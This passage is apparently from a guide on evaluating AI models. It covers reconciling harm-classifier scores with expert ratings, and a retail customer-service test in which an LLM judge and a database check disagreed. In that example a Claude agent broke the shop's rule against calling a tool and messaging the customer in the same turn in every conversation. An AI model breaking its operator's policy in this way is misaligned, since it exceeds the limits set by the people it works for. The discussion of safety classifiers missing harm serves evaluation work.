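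A change that only the experts see deserves at least as much attention. The new version may produce a kind of harm that the classifier misses, or a fall in false alarms may be hiding a rise in harm in the classifier's scores. A good first step is to read the unflagged answers that the experts called harmful. Asking the experts to guess which version wrote each answer also helps. If they can usually tell, their ratings may reflect what they expect of the new model. If they can't, and they rated both versions in the same sessions, their result should override the classifier's unchanged scores.

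When a classifier and its reference show differences in opposite directions, they are often measuring different things. Li describes a test in which two customer-service agents, one running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other GPT-4o, handled simulated retail requests. The reference checked whether the shop's database ended up correct, which it did 71% of the time for the Claude agent and 62% for the GPT-4o agent. GPT-6 Sol, an LLM judge, put the GPT-4o agent ahead by 17.8 points, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1.

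The shop's policy prohibited agents from calling a software tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, while GPT-4o broke it much less often. The judge cited the rule in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The judge's instructions were to assess whether the agent had followed the policy, so its strictness was defensible, but the database check did not test for compliance with the rule.

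Averaging the two results would have produced a number with no clear meaning. The shop would first have to decide whether the rule should count. In a study of harm, the equivalent step is to check that the experts and the classifier used the same rubric, prompts and baseline. If they did, and the experts' interval excludes zero, the study should report the direction of change the experts found, along with the classifier's error rates on each version. The classifier is then unfit for comparing those two versions, even if it worked well on the previous pair.
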